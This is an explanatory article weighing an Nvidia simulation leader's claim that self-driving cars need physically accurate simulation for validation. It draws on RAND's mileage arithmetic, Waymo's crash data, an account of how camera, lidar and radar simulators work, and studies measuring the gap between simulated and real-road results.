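# Rev Lebaredian's case for validating self-driving cars in physically accurate simulation

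## What does Lebaredian claim, and is he right that road testing is not enough?

A self-driving car's driving software consists of the programs and neural networks that turn readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into steering, braking and acceleration. Before a company lets the car carry people with nobody at the wheel, it has to gather evidence that the finished system is safe enough for that use, a process engineers call validation. The obvious way is to drive the car on real roads for a long time, usually with a trained person ready to take over, and count what goes wrong. The main alternative is simulation, in which a computer generates a virtual street, gives the driving software the sensor readings it would get there, and calculates what the car would do next.

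Rev Lebaredian, who leads simulation at the chip company Nvidia, argues that road testing alone is not enough to validate self-driving cars. He worries about edge cases, which are rare situations that the software may handle badly. Any one edge case might occur only once in many millions of miles, but there are a great many of them. Engineers call them all together the long tail.

Lebaredian came to simulation from film. He worked at Warner Brothers Digital and Disney's Dream Quest Images, started his own company, Steamboat Software, and joined Nvidia in 2002, according to NVIDIA's company biography, *Rev Lebaredian*. *How Nvidia plans to teach AI to live in the real world* (Schweiger, 2025) lists *Armageddon* and *Mighty Joe Young* among the films he worked on. He now leads the teams behind Omniverse, Nvidia's software for building virtual worlds that follow real physics. A virtual world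 for robots has to match the real one, whereas film artists cheat, as he explained in a December podcast, TED's *How AI robots learn just like babies—but a million times faster* (2024), by adding extra lights and breaking physical laws when it makes a better picture.

### What he has said

Lebaredian's argument, in its shortest form, is that safe and reliable autonomous machines require "training and testing in physically based virtual worlds", a line that NVIDIA (2024) attributed to him in a June press release.

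Much of what Lebaredian says in interviews is about training self-driving software, not validating it. Developers train a neural network by showing it examples and adjusting it until it behaves as they want. They then validate the finished software by gathering evidence about it without changing it. A slightly inaccurate simulator is a greater risk in validation, because a flawed test can pass a dangerous car, while flawed training data may still help and later tests can expose any harm it does.

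Lebaredian's best examples of rare situations concern training. On the TED podcast, he imagined a network that must learn to recognize a child running across the street in any light, weather or city, and then the same child with volcanic ash falling, as might happen in Hawaii. Developers can't wait for footage of that, but they can build the scene in simulation, and the computer can label the child automatically because the scene data already identifies which object is the child. He made the same point about testing in March 2025, in an interview for Calcalist's *Inside Nvidia's quest to build AI that understands physics*. He said developers often need to know how a vehicle will behave in rare situations, and a simulator can produce as many of them as they like.

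Lebaredian also uses the example of the child to make an ethical argument. On the podcast, he said that recording the scene for training would require sending a real child in front of a moving car, which would be unethical. He told Calcalist that a child running into the road is "not something we want to test in real life". He is plainly right about real children, but his argument doesn't rule out pulling a child-sized dummy across a closed track. Nobody can repeat that test in every light, weather and city, but the obstacle there is cost rather than ethics.

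Lebaredian's clearest statement on cost is about testing. He made it at an Nvidia briefing for industry analysts in August 2025, which Zeus Kerravala reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia* (2025). Lebaredian said that developers must drive an AI-controlled car for "millions and millions of miles" before releasing it, and that simulation is the best, fastest, cheapest and least dangerous place to do so. He described using the simulator both to generate training data and to test the result. His complaint to Schweiger that capturing physics from reality is "expensive, dangerous, and limited" is only about training data.

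Lebaredian also argues that a simulator must match real physics, which is more a requirement for simulation than a reason to distrust road testing. Here too he is mostly talking about training. He said on the podcast that robots that practice in an inaccurate world would learn the wrong laws of physics, and he told TIME that a robot trained in a "cartoony" world would not operate well in the real one. Accurate physics arguably matters more for testing than for training. If a simulator gives wet asphalt too much grip, and a developer uses it both to train the car's braking and to test it, the car may pass because it has learned the simulator's mistake.

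Lebaredian never says in these statements that simulation can replace road tests. In the strongest of them, he told Calcalist, "It's impossible to develop a robust and safe robotic system without advanced simulation." That makes simulation necessary, but not sufficient. A listener at the August 2025 briefing might have thought he was saying that companies could skip road tests, but he did not say that. In *Interview with Rev Lebaredian*, recorded at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, he told Rubloff that companies send out cars, collect data, train and test, and then encounter something nobody had prepared for, which they can rebuild in a simulator. In that account, companies still discover unexpected situations by driving on the road. Nvidia is careful on this point even in its sales copy, where it offers its tools for conditions beyond the reach of "physical testing alone".

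### How many miles would it take?

The rarity argument can be checked with arithmetic, at least for deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. They started from the rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a self-driving fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. Write λ for the death rate per mile, so that λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and treat each death as a separate random event. The chance that the fleet drives n miles without a death is then

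e^(−λn)

This chance shrinks as the miles add up. Once it falls to 5%, a clean record becomes hard to put down to luck, and a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the fleet's true rate is no worse than the human one. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

RAND got the same figure. Its researchers used the binomial distribution, which treats every mile as one trial, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. At rates this small, the two methods give the same answer. According to GlobalSpec, the conversion from miles to years assumes 100 cars driving around the clock all year at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years to drive the full distance.

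The 275-million-mile requirement is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so it would usually fail the test.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is no worse than the human one. GlobalSpec reports that RAND's fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to measure the rate to within 20%. Estimating the rate of a rare event that precisely requires about 96 occurrences, and at the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles to occur.

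Kalra and Paddock concluded that "test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence" of safety, at least for deaths and injuries. Paddock said in a press statement, carried by Fortune (2016), that no developer had yet driven more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions.

Lebaredian does not make this calculation in the interviews, and his "millions and millions of miles" would fall well short of the total. Others at Nvidia had made the mileage argument earlier and with bigger numbers. ECN reported that at GTC in 2018 the chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 30 test cars cover a million miles a year, and Rob Csongor, then head of the automotive business, spoke of testing on billions of miles. At the pace Huang gave, RAND's 275 million miles would take 275 years.

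Simulation is attractive because it is fast. Lebaredian told TIME that a robot can drive millions of virtual hours in one real hour. He was probably speaking loosely, but even one million hours at 25 miles per hour is 25 million miles, so RAND's 275 million miles would take eleven real hours. The formula above, however, is about real deaths on real roads. A simulated mile can stand in for a real one only to the extent that the virtual world contains the things that kill people, at about the right frequency, and the car responds to them as it would on a real road.

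### What Waymo's miles change

The hundred-car fleet in RAND's example now looks small. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is about 200 times the 2016 record. Waymo said in an earlier safety update that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, a pace that would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

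Waymo reports that its cars have had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That means about 3 crashes instead of about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, and 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, outsiders can download the data, and the methods have been peer reviewed.

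Waymo's total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but the two figures are not directly comparable. RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately. It includes them under "serious injury or worse" and says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically meaningful comparison on deaths alone. It also advises against using a national average as the benchmark, since crash rates vary a lot from place to place.

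Road evidence on nonfatal injuries now builds up quickly. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, the same formula requires about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which the whole fleet drives in less than four weeks. Kalra and Paddock were pessimistic about injuries too, but that part of their argument no longer holds for a fleet of this size. The mileage argument now applies mainly to deaths and to the time before launch.

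Lebaredian's position is strongest for the period before launch. Waymo collected these miles after it had decided that its cars were safe enough to drive without a human, so it cannot have based that decision on them. Waymo calls the crash data retrospective and says that it bases its releases of new software on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A competitor about to launch its first car has no such crash record. It can drive test miles with a specialist at the wheel, but the specialist's job is to prevent the crashes counted in the formula.

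Miles driven with old software are similarly weak evidence about new software. Waymo's totals pool every version of its software and hardware, because splitting them up would leave too few miles in each group. A new release that runs on the whole fleet for eight weeks might cover 32 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.35 deaths over that distance, so having no deaths would be almost no evidence about the release's death rate, and the release may contain a fault that no earlier version had. New vehicles raise the same problem. Waymo had more than 200 million driverless miles when it began driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 autonomously in July 2026, but it still put a specialist on board and described the phase as validation.

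The miles also cover only some kinds of roads and weather. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the five areas get no appreciable snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Waymo's experience both weakens and supports Lebaredian's argument about the long tail of rare events. Waymo says that at its scale a pedestrian suddenly appearing from behind a parked car is a regular event. If so, Lebaredian's basic example, a child running into the road, is not rare for a fleet this large. His argument depends on rarer combinations, such as a child running into the road amid volcanic ash, or in heavy snow, the example that opens the Calcalist article. A fleet can have an excellent average record without ever having encountered some situations that people face every day. If a situation arises once in a billion miles,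 there is a 76% chance that a fleet driving 271 million miles has never encountered it. Yet Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, according to Fortune, so the same situation occurs about 3,000 times a year in the country.

Waymo itself uses simulation where its road miles are not enough. It has no statistic on deaths, so it points to a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software into the simulated scenes. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

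Lebaredian is right that road testing is not enough, with the qualification about injuries. But the mileage figures do not establish his stronger claim, "impossible without advanced simulation". Kalra and Paddock concluded more broadly that the industry needed innovative testing methods, and developers can also use closed tracks, component tests and engineering review. To show that a physically accurate virtual world is required, Lebaredian would need evidence that it reveals dangers those other methods miss.

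### Nvidia's stake in the answer

Lebaredian's employer, Nvidia, would profit if everyone agreed with him, and he is open about that. "Nvidia is not going to create robots," he told Goldman (2025) in the Fortune article *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang debuts new AI platform*; the company wants to supply the computers and tools that others use to build them. He said the same about self-driving cars. He said of the market for such machines, "We believe that we will benefit if that market exists." He also mentioned that Nvidia's sales to data centers, where large simulations run, are far larger than the rest of its business.

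The assurance needs updating because Nvidia, which still does not make cars, now offers the software that drives them. In *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, Potter reported in October 2026 that carmakers can pair Hyperion, Nvidia's computers and sensors, with either Nvidia's Alpamayo driving software or their own code. Another product, Halos Safe, assembles safety evidence for regulators. A customer could therefore buy the driving software, the simulator that tests it and the system that documents the results all from Nvidia.

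Simulation also matters for competition, because Waymo has a huge fleet and most of Nvidia's customers do not. The Decoder describes Nvidia's strategy as turning the shortage of real-world data into a shortage of computing power, so that a company's progress no longer depends on how many cars it has on the road. Lebaredian, whose company sells computing power, used the slogan "For robotics, compute is data" in a 2026 remark about training quoted by The Robot Report.

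None of this undermines RAND's arithmetic. RAND does not sell simulators, and its researchers reached their conclusion about road testing years before these interviews. The commercial interest is a better reason for caution about the claim that a virtual world can match the real one closely enough for its results to count as evidence. RAND's arithmetic does not address that claim.

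## How does a sensor-accurate simulator test a self-driving car?

A simulated driving test repeats a cycle of sensor readings, decision and movement every fraction of a second until the scene ends. The reliability of a pass depends on how well the simulator handles each step, and developers put much more effort into some steps than others.

### A child on a snowy road

Calcalist's example is a child who runs onto a road in heavy snow. Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES* gives the order of the steps in AlpaSim, Nvidia's open-source simulator.

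An engineer first describes a scenario, such as a car traveling at 50 km/h down a street in falling snow and a child who runs out when the car is 30 meters away. DRIVE Sim, an earlier Nvidia simulator, stored such descriptions in Universal Scene Description, a format from the film studio Pixar. The format lets engineers set a vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, and trigger an event when the vehicle gets near something, according to Cragun's Nvidia blog post *Simulation Without Limits*.

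The simulator then needs a 3D street. For an early demonstration, Nvidia built one by scanning a 17-mile route around its California campus to an accuracy of 5 centimeters. A newer method, neural reconstruction, builds the scene from the camera and lidar recordings of an ordinary drive. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test center, explains that Nvidia's version, NuRec, fits millions of tiny, colored, translucent blobs to the recorded images. NuRec keeps vehicles, pedestrians, the road and the background in separate layers, so an engineer can delete a car or move it. If the recording has no child in it, another tool can turn a few photographs of a pedestrian into a 3D figure to insert.

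The simulator also has to move the other road users. The simplest method is to replay the recorded traffic, and *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that a recent AlpaSim competition track works this way. But if the test car brakes for the child, the recorded car behind it doesn't brake and may drive into it. This may help explain why rear collisions made up 5.3 percentage points of the 6.9% collision rate that *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports for Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. Replay also can't show how the child would react to the test car, and a real child might freeze or turn back.

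Developers can instead control the other drivers with simple rules, such as keeping a safe distance, or with a neural network that imitates human behavior. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto uses both, but mostly for cut-ins, near misses and emergency braking. For other scenarios it prefers replay because the results are easier to repeat, according to *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, which NVIDIA wrote with Li Auto.

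Once everyone is in position, the simulator computes the sensor data and passes them to the driving software, which plans a path as it would on the road. A controller turns the path into steering and braking. A simplified model of the car responds, and a physics module keeps the car on the ground.

On snow, the model of the car matters a great deal. A car braking from speed v on a road with friction coefficient μ needs a distance of

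d = v² / (2μg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h this gives about 12 meters for μ = 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, and about 49 meters for μ = 0.2, a typical value for packed snow. The child is 30 meters away. A simulator that turns the road white but leaves the grip unchanged will pass a car that would have hit the child.

Li Auto says detailed vehicle dynamics are "rarely the primary constraint" when it tests driving software. It wants a virtual car that follows the planned path to within 0.2 meters sideways and 0.5 meters lengthways, so that engineers can attribute any failure to the software. That makes sense for finding planning mistakes on a dry road, but on snow the danger is that the car won't follow the planned path.

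The simulator now updates every position and starts the next cycle. At ten cycles a second, a 20-second test runs for 200 cycles. A separate program scores the log afterward. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), for example, counts a run in AlpaSim as a success if the car completes its route without leaving the road or causing a collision. Such checks use geometry from a map and a mesh of the ground, according to *OpenLongTail* (2026). A badly drawn image can therefore cause a driving error without directly corrupting the score.

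### What cameras, lidar and radar require

A camera model has to reproduce the ways a real camera alters a scene. Real lenses bend straight lines, especially the fisheye lenses used for parking. Most car cameras also expose an image row by row, so a fast-moving object comes out slanted, and each camera processes color a little differently. NuRec can reproduce these effects, and its settings include windshield distortion.

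A lidar model must fire virtual laser pulses at the same angles as the real device and give every returned point its own timestamp. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 meters during a tenth-of-a-second sweep, so a model that treated the sweep as a snapshot would put objects in slightly wrong places. NuRec also estimates the chance that each pulse will fail to return and discards those more likely than not to be lost. NuRec can simulate only the lidar that recorded the original drive, which is a limitation for a company choosing a new sensor.

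Radar is even harder to simulate. Holder and colleagues (2018) took measurements to show why it is difficult to model and identified three main challenges: radio waves reach the sensor by several routes, the strength of an echo depends heavily on the angle from which it comes, and two objects close together can merge into one reading. A radar might therefore fail to distinguish a child from the parked van beside them.

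DRIVE Sim handles the radar signal's several routes with ray tracing, which follows individual rays through the scene. When a ray hits a surface, the simulator creates new rays for what bounces off and what passes through, based on how the material behaves at the radar's wavelength. A real radar then filters its echoes, using methods that manufacturers usually keep secret. NVIDIA approximates this filtering, though suppliers can add their own exact version. NVIDIA has also checked the model against a physical radar.

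Ray tracing matters for cameras for a similar reason. Games traditionally use rasterization, a faster technique that draws the surfaces in view and approximates light that has bounced off other surfaces. Those approximations fail in a tunnel, where most of the light is indirect, or beside a shiny tanker truck. Ray tracing can also show a wet road reflecting a car that is outside the picture. When a low sun glares off snow, ray tracing calculates how much light reaches the lens, but the camera model must still accurately reproduce how the lens and chip respond to too much light.

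### Open loop, closed loop and the car's own computer

The simulation described so far is closed-loop, meaning the car's actions change what its sensors record next. An open-loop test replays a fixed recording, so if the software brakes for the child, the next image still shows the street from wherever the recording car went. The engineer learns how the software responds at that moment, but not whether a small steering error would have grown into a large one.

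Many tests fall between the two. In the first version of the benchmark NAVSIM, the software plans once and gets no feedback, so the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the benchmark as open-loop, even though it uses simulation to score the plan. Li Auto often lets the car follow its recorded path and hands control to the driving software only at a chosen moment. This keeps the images close to what the cameras recorded, and the software still has to respond to the child by itself. But the test can't show mistakes the software would have made earlier, such as approaching too fast.

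A closed loop also needs to respond quickly. OmniDreams, an Nvidia system that generates camera images with a neural network, produces four-camera video in chunks of 533 milliseconds, and the car commits to its path for the whole chunk. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7.4 meters before it can respond to anything new. Nvidia hopes to reduce the chunks to single frames.

Engineers must also decide which parts of the real car to include. They can run the driving software on ordinary servers, which lets the simulation go slower or faster than real time. Or they can plug in the computer that will sit in the car, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. NVIDIA (2018) introduced DRIVE Constellation to do this. One server generated the sensor data, another contained the car's computer, and the two exchanged data and driving commands 30 times a second. Such a test can catch correct driving decisions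 that come too late. A test that pauses the virtual world while the software computes would miss the delay.

Danny Shapiro of Nvidia wrote in Axios' *To be safe in the real world, AVs must spend time* that engineers could also drive other virtual cars and cut off or tailgate the one under test. He admitted that scripted scenarios lack the diversity and unpredictability of real traffic, and offered human drivers as a partial remedy.

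DRIVE Sim could also skip the sensors and give the planning software the position of every object, according to Cragun in *NVIDIA DRIVE Sim Powered by Omniverse Available for Early Access This Summer*. This is a convenient way to test braking decisions, but it doesn't test whether the car can spot a child through falling snow.

### How many tests are in one scenario?

Suppose the engineer varies eight details of the snowy road: the car's speed, the child's speed, the child's starting point, the moment the child runs, the snowfall, the daylight, the grip and the position of a parked van. With five values for each, the number of combinations is

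5⁸ = 390,625

At 20 seconds each, the tests add up to about 2,170 hours of driving. One hardware-in-the-loop rig would take 90 days to run them in real time.

Large companies can run this many tests. NVIDIA says its internal system evaluates 4 million clips a day, so if one clip counts as one test, the whole set would take about a tenth of a day. But a ninth detail with five values would push the total to nearly 2 million, and many more than nine things can vary on a street. Five values per detail are also rather few. If the engineer tries car speeds of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 km/h, the tests will miss a fault that appears only at 46 km/h. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations to run, and NVIDIA's partner Foretellix sells software for managing that choice.

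### From DRIVE Sim to AlpaSim

The DRIVE Sim software generated the sensor data on DRIVE Constellation. Nvidia built it on a game engine and moved it to Omniverse in 2021. Cragun said the company made the move because game engines are not meant for scientific, repeatable simulation. An engineer who changes one line of braking code needs to know that any difference in the result comes from that line, so the simulator has to control the timing of every sensor and process.

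In 2024 Nvidia began to offer its sensor simulation separately. Omniverse Cloud Sensor RTX, which Pipeline's *NVIDIA Announces Omniverse Microservices* covered, combines real recordings with synthetic data. Nvidia had already announced Omniverse interfaces that let users of other simulators, such as the open-source CARLA, add its sensor simulation. Makers of cameras, lidar and radar were to supply models of their own devices, which makes sense because they know those devices best.

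DRIVE Sim is no longer a product name. In *Drive Sim*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply to someone who wanted to use it says the program has closed and its technology has moved into the Omniverse interfaces. By December 2026, DRIVE Sim's old web page had become *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation*, which lists AlpaSim, NuRec and Cosmos 3 but doesn't mention DRIVE Sim.

Those newer names came with a change of method. In January 2025, Nvidia introduced Cosmos, its family of world models, which are neural networks trained mostly on video to predict or generate how a physical scene looks and changes. The NuRec libraries followed in August 2025, and in January 2026 Nvidia presented AlpaSim alongside the Alpamayo driving models. AlpaSim normally gets its images from NuRec, but *OmniDreams* replaced NuRec with a world model derived from Cosmos. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models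 for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced more world models in November.

Nvidia also offers AlpaGym, which trains driving software by trial and error inside AlpaSim, the same simulator that developers use to test it.

### What "physically accurate" means now

Nvidia called DRIVE Sim physically accurate mainly because it calculated light from equations. Lebaredian told Calcalist that classical simulations rely on established physical equations, need enormous computing power and give only estimated results. AI-based simulations, known as world models, instead learn physical laws from real-world data, he said. They learn mainly from video, though he conceded that it "doesn't contain all the necessary information". Physics textbooks and simpler simulators, which supply objects' speeds and positions, help to fill the gaps.

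This is a little unfair to equations. A learned simulation also gives only estimates, and it isn't necessarily cheap. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* acknowledges that generating video takes much more computing than rendering a reconstructed scene. (Full ray tracing is expensive too, so Lebaredian may still be right about the comparison he was making.)

Equations give an engineer the most control. An engineer who wants a friction coefficient of 0.2 and the sun 5 degrees above the horizon can type in those numbers. The engineer can also read the equations and see what they leave out, which is about as close to a guarantee as simulation gets. But realism suffers, because the virtual street contains only what somebody thought to model, and slush, dirty snowbanks and the way a child runs take a lot of work to build.

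NuRec's realism comes from recordings of the street, so it holds only near the path of the recording car. If the test car swerves around the child, the simulator must show the street from places where no camera has been, and the image can blur, show ghost images or lose parts of objects. Nvidia's AlpaSim tests therefore ignore collisions that happen when the car is more than 4 meters from the recorded path, such as when it swerves too far and hits a tree.

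World models such as OmniDreams can generate scenes that reconstructions can't, including snowstorms, a mattress on a car roof, or pedestrians whose legs move naturally. OmniDreams starts from one image, a written description and a diagram of lanes and boxes that marks where everything should be. Adding "snow" to the description changes the camera images but not the tires' grip, which the engineer has to reduce in the separate model that moves the car. So in this setup the network has mostly learned how the world looks, while the car's motion, including whether it stops in time, still comes from equations.

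Engineers also lose some control over the scene. Nvidia trained a variant of OmniDreams to animate unusual objects, such as animals, that an engineer adds to the first image without giving them a box in the diagram. The network generates plausible motion for these objects, but the simulator has no position for them, so a scoring program that relies on the simulator's geometry cannot detect whether the car hit one.

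The images also drift, because the network builds each new frame partly on its own earlier ones. Nvidia measured this with FVD, a score for how much generated video differs from real video (lower is better). Over a 20-second run, the score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, even with a training change that reduced the problem. The researchers consider the quality decent even after several minutes, but a hazard that appears late in a run, such as a child running into the road, is still shown less faithfully than one that appears early.

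A simulated image can also look more convincing to a person without being more accurate. Nvidia and Li Auto report that Nvidia's Harmonizer, a neural network that cleans up reconstructed scenes and adds missing shadows, makes the scenes look obviously better. But they also report that it usually lowers measured image quality and the performance of software that interprets the images, unless the developer retrains it on a few thousand images from the car's own cameras.

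## How closely do simulated results match the road?

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a driving system behaves in simulation and on the road in the same situation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead engineers. False confidence occurs when a simulator hides a failure that the real car would have, and a false alarm occurs when the simulated car fails but the real one would not. False confidence can put a dangerous car on the road, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

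Engineers can look for differences between simulation and the road at three levels. The first is the sensor data, such as a real and a simulated image of a child in the snow. The second is what the perception network, the part of the driving software that finds objects, detects in each image. The third is what the whole car does, including where it stops.

Even if a car's detections in simulation closely match those on the road, its planned motion may not. A network might find the child in both the simulated and real images, but half a second later in the real ones. That would barely change its detection score, but at 50 km/h the car would travel another 7 meters before detecting the child. *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023), a study of simulated lidar by researchers at the self-driving truck company Waabi, found that the usual detection scores were not strong indicators of how much the car's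 planned motion differed between simulation and reality.

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 107 compare sensor data or detections, 96 compare driving behavior, and 34 compare safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 report more than one kind of measure.

### Nvidia's tests of its simulated sensors

Nvidia published tests of the simulated cameras, lidar and radar in DRIVE Sim, a simulator it has since retired. The tests show where sensor models built from equations match real sensors and where they don't. They do not cover the reconstructed and generated scenes in Nvidia's newer tools.

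For the camera test, Nvidia photographed charts of black-and-white patterns in a lab with the 12 cameras of its standard sensor set. Its calibration software used the photographs to calculate the position of each camera and chart. Engineers placed virtual cameras and charts at those positions, rendered the images and ran the same software on them. The two sets of camera positions agreed to within 3 centimeters, and the largest lens error, in the front fisheye camera, was 0.58% of the field of view. The corners of the patterns were on average 1.4 pixels from their places in the real photographs, or 1.62 pixels with faster, real-time rendering. Nvidia accepts errors of up to 2 pixels when it calibrates real cameras. It gives the error in the cameras' direction as 0.4 degrees in one place and 0.041 degrees in another. At 50 meters, the first error would shift an object by 35 centimeters and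 the second by 4.

Colors matched closely too, though Nvidia scored them with a formula based on human eyesight and left tests of the effect on neural networks for later. No standard existed for acceptable error, so Nvidia used the error of its own real-world calibrations as the limit. The results show that the renderer draws a well-lit chart in the right place, which is necessary but far from enough to show that it can accurately simulate a scene such as a child in falling snow.

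To test its simulated lidar, NVIDIA first compared the angles and timing of the simulated pulses with the manufacturer's specification and found no deviation beyond the random noise its engineers had added. It then used a car's lidar at a California test track to scan two flat panels, one that reflects 5% of the light and one that reflects 84%, at five distances from about 7.5 to 102 meters. The main measure was the share of expected points that came back from the panel. With nothing between the car and the panel, the real and simulated shares agreed to within about 7% at every distance.

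Then Nvidia put a sheet of clear plexiglass in front of the panels. At 103 meters, the brighter panel returned 46% of the expected points in reality and 78% in simulation. Nvidia's main explanation is that the model left out sunlight glinting off the plexiglass. The simulated echoes from the brighter panel were also more than twice as strong as the real ones out to 22 meters. Nvidia attributes this to the panels, the sensor's settings and the conditions on the day, and an earlier recording of a 5% panel did come within 7% of the simulated strength. To its credit, Nvidia did not retune the model between tests to improve the match.

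The simulated radar did not match the real one at telling close objects apart. NVIDIA moved metal reflectors through 1,211 positions and found similar errors in distance, direction and echo strength for both radars. But when it put one reflector half a meter behind another, 50 meters away, the real radar's long-range scan always merged them into one detection, while the simulated radar did so in only 5% of scans. That model would give a developer false confidence that the radar could distinguish a child from a parked van close by. The model could also err the other way, reporting two objects in 40% of scans at 100 meters when there was only one. NVIDIA attributes the differences partly to its approximation of the supplier's filtering, and it left cars and pedestrians for later experiments.

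Researchers also have to decide how to measure such differences. *Comprehensive Assessment of LiDAR Evaluation Metrics* (2025) tested measures for comparing real and simulated lidar scans. It varied the noise, density, distortion and sensor orientation to see which measures responded properly.

### What driving software does with simulated images

A more direct test is to feed real and simulated images of the same drive to the same driving software. *DecoupleGS* (2026) did this with UniAD, a neural network that plans a path from camera images. The average error of the planned path was 0.76 meters with real images and 0.82 to 1.15 meters with images from four neural simulators, an increase of 8% to 51%. UniAD's paths also came closer to a collision in simulation, where the shortest time to collision was 2.4 to 3.3 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds with real images.

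These errors would mostly produce false alarms, since the software looks worse in simulation than it is. The researchers' own simulator had the smallest gap, which is a reason for some caution. The test was also open-loop, so a bad path never changed the next image. Average error is also an incomplete measure, because two sets of images may give the same average while the software makes its mistakes in different scenes.

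*Cam2Sim* (2026) turned recordings of real urban driving into scenes for the CARLA simulator and ran closed-loop tests in which a camera-based driving network steered through them. The network's behavior was closer to the real drive in these scenes than in ordinary CARLA graphics, but the evaluation covered only one urban scenario.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* compares its generated video with images from NuRec, Nvidia's reconstruction tool, and reports that the generated video keeps the same lanes, traffic and layout. Both are simulators, so if they leave out the same glare, their images will agree and still mislead the developer.

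### Small cars on indoor tracks

University researchers have run some of the clearest tests of whole-car behavior on toy-sized vehicles, which can crash without hurting anyone. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-meter track with a virtual copy of both. They tested three driving networks, each trained once on real images and once on simulated ones. The steering commands were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and on the real track, but the cars' paths differed, and the real car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Comparing only the steering commands would have made the simulation look accurate.

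They then corrupted the camera images with blur, noise, fog and other effects, and compared 285 pairs of laps. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of pairs, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. For validation, the most worrying number is that 25 of the 86 laps that passed in simulation failed on the real track. (Some of the difference may come from the separate training of the real and virtual networks.)

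The simulator did help identify which passes to distrust. Stocco and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty during its simulated lap and selected only the passes with above-average uncertainty for real testing. This would have skipped 44 of the 86 real laps and still caught 21 of the 25 failures.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, went further and looked for the cause of the gap. They tested a lidar-based system and a camera-based network on a similar small car in four ways: on the real track, in pure simulation, with a real car driving on simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, where a computer adds virtual objects to the real car's sensor data. On an easy course, every run succeeded in every setting. On harder ones, the numbers of failed runs were very different:

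| Test | Real track | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar system, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

Pure simulation gave false confidence in the lidar system and a false alarm about the camera network on the same course. In an unfamiliar room, it gave false confidence in the camera network too. So a developer can't assume that a simulator consistently understates or overstates performance and adjust for it. The runs are few. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 4 against 0 in about 8% of such experiments, but 5 against 0 in less than 1%.

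For the lidar system, the researchers traced the gap to perception. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight runs both on the track and in simulation, and the average difference between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 meters. The simulated car's motion was also wrong, but this mattered less than perception on these courses. With the same throttle, the simulated car went 30% farther than the real one, and it turned left in a circle with a radius 45% too small.

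The simulator used ordinary game graphics, the tracks were indoors and the car was small, so the failure rates are weak evidence about Nvidia's tools or a full-sized car. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect industrial simulators to have similar problems, but to a different degree.

### Waabi's 99.7%

Waabi tested its simulator against full-sized trucks. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes the method; she founded the company and runs it. Waabi records a real drive, rebuilds it in simulation with the same traffic, weather and road conditions, and lets the same release of its software drive. It then compares the two paths:

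realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. Its method of comparing matched drives is a good one because, as Urtasun points out, a simulator can produce the right number of hard brakes for the wrong reasons. A truck might brake for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for bits of tire on the real highway, and only such a comparison would reveal the difference.

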